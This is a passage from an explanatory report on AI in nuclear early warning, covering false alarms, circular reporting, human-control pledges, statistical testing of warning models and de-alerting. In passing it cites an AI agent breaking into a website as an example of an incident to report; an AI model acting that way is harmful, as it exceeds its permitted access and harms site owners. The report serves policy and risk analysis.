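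Neither fake led a government to act, as far as is publicly known. A state with its own satellites can check whether an army is really mobilising, and a leader can telephone the person in the video. Deepfakes seem more dangerous when they are picked up by software that monitors news and social media for signs of war. The software could count a fake mobilisation announcement as real, and treat copies on many websites as separate reports. An analyst who read its summary might never see the video.

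### Leaders with too much information

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin, a security policy specialist at Stanford University, are concerned with how leaders respond to information, whether or not it is true. They argue that AI can produce warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can absorb them, and that people under such pressure attend to whatever seems most urgent. Stopping an attack is easier to picture than the famine and collapse that would follow a nuclear war.

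Slovic and Lin support this with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran and could choose to end it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. In one group, 31.6 per cent supported a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, while 27.6 per cent of a separate group supported one that would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin call this "psychic numbing", meaning that feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims. When participants later saw the two strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent.

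Participants responded inconsistently to the casualty figures, even though these were the kind of plain, accurate information that better software might supply. This is good evidence that accuracy alone does not ensure sound decisions, but weaker evidence about warning. The participants were members of the public deciding whether to use nuclear weapons first, with no AI involved and no apparent incoming missiles. The claim that a flood of AI-written reports would worsen a president's judgement has not been tested directly.

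### When a launch warning follows a false report

A false intelligence report does the most harm if a sensor then raises a false alarm, because leaders who already expect an attack are more likely to believe the alarm. Software that repeats one report in several places can make this much worse.

In the illustrative warning system, the chance of attack was 1 in 1,000 a year, or about 1 in 52,000 in any one week. Suppose an agency receives a report of attack preparations, and such reports are 20 times as common before an attack as at other times. The report raises the chance of attack that week to about 1 in 2,600. If software at two other agencies then summarises the same report, and a leader mistakes the three documents for separate findings, the leader would multiply the odds by 20 three times, or by 8,000 in total.

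| What the leader has received | Apparent chance of attack that week | Apparent chance that a launch alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.002% | 0.2% |
| One report | 0.04% | 4% |
| One report in three versions, counted as three | 13% | 94% |

The evidence in the last two rows is identical, so the correct figure for the alarm is still 4 per cent. If the report was false, as with the Chinese ship, even that is too high. Intelligence analysts call this problem circular reporting and had to guard against it long before AI. Generated summaries make it harder to spot because each can use different words.

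Whether NORAD still gives strategic intelligence the same weight as a sensor is not public. If it does, one false intelligence report and one faulty sensor could be enough for a high-confidence assessment.

### When better intelligence calms a crisis

Better intelligence can also show leaders that no attack is coming. In 1961 American reconnaissance satellites revealed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many officials had feared. In February 2022, three days after invading Ukraine, Putin announced that he was putting Russia's nuclear forces on special alert. Surveillance allowed American officials to check his announcement against what those forces were doing. They said they had seen no matching change and left their own alert level unchanged.

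If a reliable monitoring system finds no signs of preparation, that is useful evidence against an attack. The arithmetic is the same as for a false report. Suppose a system would detect preparations before 90 per cent of attacks and rarely reported any at other times. If it detected nothing, the odds of an attack would fall about tenfold. In the earlier crisis example, the chance that a launch alarm was real would drop from 17 per cent to about 2 per cent. Machine learning could help because it can check hundreds of sites each day and compare them with their usual activity, which human analysts rarely have time to do.

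The absence of visible preparations is only limited reassurance. Missile submarines already at sea and silo missiles on constant alert need few preparations, so a surprise attack might produce no visible signs, and leaders who fear such an attack will take little comfort from quiet bases. To reassure them at all, the system must also report normal activity as regularly as unusual activity, for instance that 47 of 50 launchers are in their garrisons, as on most days. RYaN's officers, by contrast, had orders to look only for signs of war.

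## Which rules, tests and agreements reduce the risk?

Most official promises about AI and nuclear weapons concern the decision to launch. A government could keep those promises and still rely on badly tested software to warn of an attack. The risk of a false warning depends more on how armed forces test that software, and on older agreements that make an alarm easier to explain or less urgent.

### Promises to keep humans in control

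| Rule | Status | Covers the decision to launch? | Covers warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American policy, 2022 | Policy that a president can change | Yes | Yes, through the word "informing" |
| Biden and Xi statement, November 2024 | Not binding | Yes | No |
| US defence authorisation law for 2025, section 1638 | Law, but only a statement of policy | Yes, the carrying out of the decision | Not by name |
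| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Not binding | Yes | Probably |
| Trump and Xi understanding, November 2026 | Spoken | Yes | No |

The American policy comes from the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which commits the United States to keeping a person involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that he suggested a rule like this at the White House in mid-2021, and that Defense Department officials wondered why anyone would let AI make such decisions. General Cotton repeated the commitment to Congress in March 2025, after the change of president.

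The policy covers warning because it includes the word "informing", so an algorithm could not properly send an attack assessment to the president without a person in between. But the policy doesn't prohibit the use of AI in warning, and it doesn't require the person to have any particular evidence or time. The fictional sergeant at Buckley, who had under two minutes and no access to the raw data, would still count as a human in the loop.

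Britain and France made a similar promise in 2022, in a working paper they submitted to the UN with the United States. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. He also found that the State Department's first draft of a declaration on military AI included the promise, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is much narrower than the American policy and has no means of verification. China could fuse all its sensor data into a single assessment, require no second sensor to confirm it, and still comply as long as Xi gave the launch order himself. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House under Biden, told ChinaTalk that he would not call the statement an agreement, though he counted it a success to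 get the same sentence into both governments' accounts of the meeting.

According to Hays, section 1638 of the US defence authorisation law for the 2025 financial year states that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It mentions how the weapons function, how messages from commanders are checked, and the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. All of these protect against an unauthorised or accidental launch, but none would stop a launch that a president ordered because of a false alarm.

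### The UN vote

In 2025 Mexico proposed a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) covers nuclear command, control and communications systems and includes a clause on human control. In American usage those systems include early warning, so the resolution is broader than the Biden and Xi statement, though other governments may read it more narrowly.

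The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. Eight countries had opposed it in committee, but China, India and Pakistan, the other nuclear-armed states, were not among them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the committee also approved a broader text on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia opposed.

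The United States, Britain and France all promised human control in 2022, so opposition to human control itself is very unlikely to explain their votes against the resolution. But General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and this one has little force because most nuclear-armed states reject it.

The five-yearly review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the other main UN forum, produced no agreement on the subject. It ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The 2015 and 2022 reviews also ended without consensus.

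In October 2026 India told the UN that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, another promise that does not cover early warning (News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026)). The same week Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, named early warning as one of the areas AI was entering and said it was hard to tell when people were losing control. The institute was opening a forum on military AI, and ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) reports that the forum's parent centre receives money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Geiss was vague about what the forum would do.

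### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that after a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

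The United States and China could use their planned AI incident channel for a false missile warning, but they would first need rules for reporting incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each country would need to make its AI companies report incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. His example was an AI agent that breaks into a website. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Neither described a case in which an officer is unsure whether an attack is under way and has only minutes to ask.

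Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying afterwards that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That wording covers a nuclear strike but not a warning of one. The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying only that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

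### Testing a warning model

Engineers can test a warning model on old recordings, on simulated attacks and on live data.

Replay means running recordings from past years through the new model and comparing its reports with what each event turned out to be. The recordings have to contain the raw images, because an archive of processed reports leaves out whatever the old software discarded. Engineers also have to keep whole years of data out of the training set and use them for testing. If they divided the images at random, frames of the same cloud could appear in both training and testing, and the model might pass by recognising that cloud.

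The largest gap in the recordings is the absence of a real nuclear attack, which engineers can fill with simulated ones. They can add artificial exhaust plumes to real satellite images and vary the number of missiles and the cloud cover. They can also switch off a sensor in some runs. The results apply only to the kinds of attack the engineers thought of.

In shadow operation, the new software and the old system process the same live data, and engineers investigate each case in which they disagree. This tests the model on current satellites and weather, and it measures missed launches quickly because there are thousands of launches a year. If the model detected 3,000 in a row, engineers could say with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 launches of that sort. Crews ignore the model during the trial, so the trial doesn't show how much they would trust it later.

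### How long a clean record would have to be

False alarms of attack are much harder to measure than missed launches because they are rare. Suppose they arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of having none in n years is:

P(no false alarms in n years) = e^(−λn)

The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate λ at which there would be only a 5 per cent chance of seeing no false alarms. Setting e^(−λn) to 0.05 gives λ = ln(20) ÷ n, or about 3 ÷ n.

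| Years without a false alarm | Highest rate that the record cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 a year |
| 10 | 1 in about 3 years |
| 30 | 1 in 10 years |
| 100 | 1 in about 33 years |
| 300 | 1 in 100 years |

Ten years without a false alarm are therefore consistent with a long-run rate of about one every three years. Such a record would still be some reassurance, since the illustrative detector, which averages one false alarm every two years, would have less than a 1 per cent chance of achieving it. But engineers would need some 300 years without a false alarm to show that a system gives fewer than one a century.

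Even a very good system would often fail a test that requires 300 years without a false alarm. A system that averaged one false alarm a century would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing. To have an 80 per cent chance, it would need to average about one in 1,350 years. A single false alarm during the test would extend its required length from 300 years to about 475.

Replaying old images can lengthen the record, because a computer can run 20 years of images in far less than 20 years. If the model raised no false alarms in those images, the upper bound on its false alarm rate would be about one in seven years. Adding satellites helps less than it seems to, because ten satellites that use the same software and observe the same clouds do not give ten independent records.

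Each change to the software also resets its record of live use, so a model that engineers retrain every year never has more than a year of live experience. They can replay archived data through each new version, but if they keep adjusting the model until it gives no false alarms on that data, they have in effect trained it on the archive, and the result is weak evidence of how it will perform live.

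### Evidence that could stand in for it

Testing each step of the warning process separately can substitute for testing the whole process directly. Suppose the satellite software gives one false alarm every two years, a rate that a long archive can measure fairly well, and the radar software wrongly confirms none of 3,000 harmless test events. The radar software's error rate is then probably below 1 in 1,000. If so, the radar would confirm a false satellite alarm less than once in 2,000 years. Showing this directly would take about 6,000 years without such an error.

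That calculation holds only if the two sensors fail independently, and testing the two programs separately would not reveal a shared fault. To find one, engineers would have to replay recordings that both sensors made at the same time and deliberately break the equipment the sensors share.

Another substitute is to count lesser alarms, which are common enough to measure. If new software running in shadow alongside the existing system in 1983 had called for only half of that year's 255 American conferences on possible threats, chance could not plausibly explain the difference. But lesser alarms may not rise and fall with serious ones, and in the American conference counts for 1977 to 1983 they did not.

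Engineers can also look for failures instead of waiting for them. They can test the model on images from the hours when reflected sunlight is most likely to mislead a satellite, and have a separate team search for inputs that fool it. Engineers can then fix any failures found this way. Finding none is harder to interpret, because nobody can use the team's effort to calculate how many years the model would run without a failure.

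Some guarantees come from a system's design and don't require a long record. For example, a filter that can only discard detections cannot add false alarms. The most defensible approach may be to rely on such limits wherever possible and use statistics to look for missed launches, which show up quickly.

### Proposals for official tests

The most detailed proposal for official testing is *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow. Under this proposal, Strategic Command, two Pentagon policy offices, the research agency DARPA and the agency that maintains American warheads would write a common standard for judging AI in nuclear systems. The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would then apply it.

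The standard could include three kinds of test. Evaluators would measure how often a model invents false information when given data like what it would handle in service, which might be secret. They would observe operators using the system when tired, distracted or under pressure. A red team, a group that plays the enemy, would attack the system to see how the software and its operators react. The memo also recommends that DARPA and the AI office join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the Pentagon and Energy Department body that approves requirements for nuclear weapons, because the council's members lack expertise in AI.

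The test on tired operators is the best part of the proposal, since shadow operation can't supply that evidence. The memo has gaps on early warning. Invented information is mainly a fault of generative AI, whereas a launch detector fails by misclassifying a flash. The memo also sets no pass mark, such as a maximum rate of false alarms, and no rule that a failed test would stop deployment. Strategic Command would help to write the standard, apply it and use the equipment, so it would be sensible to add an outside evaluator.

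Shanahan wants similar studies to also cover the conventional sensors and intelligence tools that feed nuclear systems. He proposes mapping the ways AI could influence a nuclear decision, from the most likely to the most dangerous, and giving the results to senior leaders. The false report about the Chinese ship in 2026 supports this wider scope, because a test limited to warning systems would not have covered the chatbot that produced the report.

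A report for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, proposes a halt on the riskiest AI models until governments agree on a risk framework. For other models, it favours official talks on human control and unofficial talks among specialists on how to ensure that control in practice. The halt would affect early warning only if governments classed AI launch detection as high-risk, and governments would have no obvious way to check each other's software.

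Agahi suggests using AI to look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to faulty equipment. This use would be easier to test because sensors break often enough to supply real examples. A wrong answer would usually lead only to an unnecessary inspection. The AI would have to monitor the computers as well as the sensors to catch a fault like the one in June 1980.

### Telling other countries about launches

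A simple way to keep a harmless rocket from being mistaken for an attack is to announce its launch in advance. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of planned missile launches that would go beyond their own territory in the other's direction. They also agreed to tell each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of war. Under a 1988 agreement, each country gives at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range missile from land or sea, including the date, launch area and impact area. When Russia suspended the New START arms treaty in 2023, it said it would continue to follow the 1988 agreement.

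India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, and Russia and China signed a launch notification agreement in 2009. More than 140 countries have joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a 2002 commitment to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, but China has not. China did tell the United States before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, though no treaty required it to.

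A launch announced in advance is more likely to be harmless, and warning crews can compare the track on their screens with the one in the notice. This works only if the notice reaches them. In 1995, Norway's notice of a research rocket launch did not reach Russian radar crews, so governments should send notices straight to the warning centres.

Governments cannot give advance notice of an accidental launch. In March 2022 India fired a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake and publicly acknowledged it two days later. The two countries' 2005 agreement on notice of missile tests covers only ballistic missiles, so it would not have required notice even if the launch had been planned. For accidents, governments need a telephone line that officers will use within minutes of the launch.

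### The shared warning centre that never opened

Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed in June 2000 to open a joint centre in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would exchange data from both countries' warning systems. This had already worked on a small scale around New Year 2000, when Russian officers joined Americans in Colorado to watch for false warnings caused by computers misreading the new date. A second agreement, in December 2000, would have added notices of most space launches and allowed other countries to take part.

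The Moscow centre never opened. Officials argued over taxes and liability for construction accidents, and then relations between the two countries worsened. Neither government seems likely to revive it while Russia is at war in Ukraine.

The value of shared data depends on who might be attacking. If Russia feared an American attack, an American report of "no launch" would do little to reassure it, because an attacker would send the same report. The centre would have been more useful when a third country launched a rocket, as Norway did, because neither side had a reason to lie about it. Regular exchanges in calm years would also have shown each side how the other's sensors behaved, which might have made a forged report easier to spot.

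### Lowering alert levels

Lower alert levels make it harder to launch in response to a false alarm, though they do not prevent false alarms. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older land-based missiles off alert, and a week later Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would do the same with about 500 Soviet missiles. In 1994 Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, but crews could reverse this in minutes, and it did little about false alarms. Every year since 1998, India has proposed a UN resolution calling for nuclear powers to take weapons off high alert.

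American commanders have objected to going further, arguing among other things that the phrase "hair-trigger alert" is misleading. General Kevin Chilton, who led Strategic Command until 2011, compared the missiles to a gun in a locked holster that two people can open only with the president's order. This is a good answer to the fear of an unauthorised launch, but not to the fear that a false alarm might lead the president to give that order.

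The more serious objection to taking missiles off alert is that, in a crisis, the first side to restore them would have an advantage, and the other might interpret the work as preparation for an attack. The measure could then create a false strategic warning. The Obama administration gave this reason in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review for keeping the existing alert levels. Verification is also difficult, since an inspector can examine a silo but cannot follow a submarine without giving away its position.

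Commanders also say that keeping missiles ready to fire discourages a first strike, because an attacker cannot be sure of catching them in their silos. The strength of this argument depends on a country's other nuclear forces. Submarines carry roughly half of the American warheads on deployed long-range weapons, and an attacker that destroyed every silo would still face retaliation from submarines at sea.

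The objection that visibly restoring missiles to alert could worsen a crisis is convincing against removing warheads or disabling launch equipment. It is much weaker against Brown and Lewis's proposal to change the plan but not the missiles, since there would be nothing visible to restore. In 2013 Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launching under attack, but to keep the ability to do so.

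### Forces that can survive an attack

A government can take the risk of waiting out an alarm if enough of its weapons, and the means of commanding them, would survive a real attack. Submarines at sea, missiles on mobile launchers and command posts in aircraft all serve this purpose. If leaders fear that the first warheads would kill them or cut their communications, they are under pressure to decide quickly even when the weapons are safe.

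AI could weaken this protection by helping countries find each other's submarines and mobile launchers. Shanahan regards this use as especially destabilising, because a country that doubts its weapons would survive an attack has more reason to strike first. The Federation's memo adds that it could set off an arms race. Neither offers evidence that AI can reliably find submarines yet. But a country that came to believe its submarines were exposed would also have a reason to adopt launch on warning, which would make every false alarm in its own system more dangerous.
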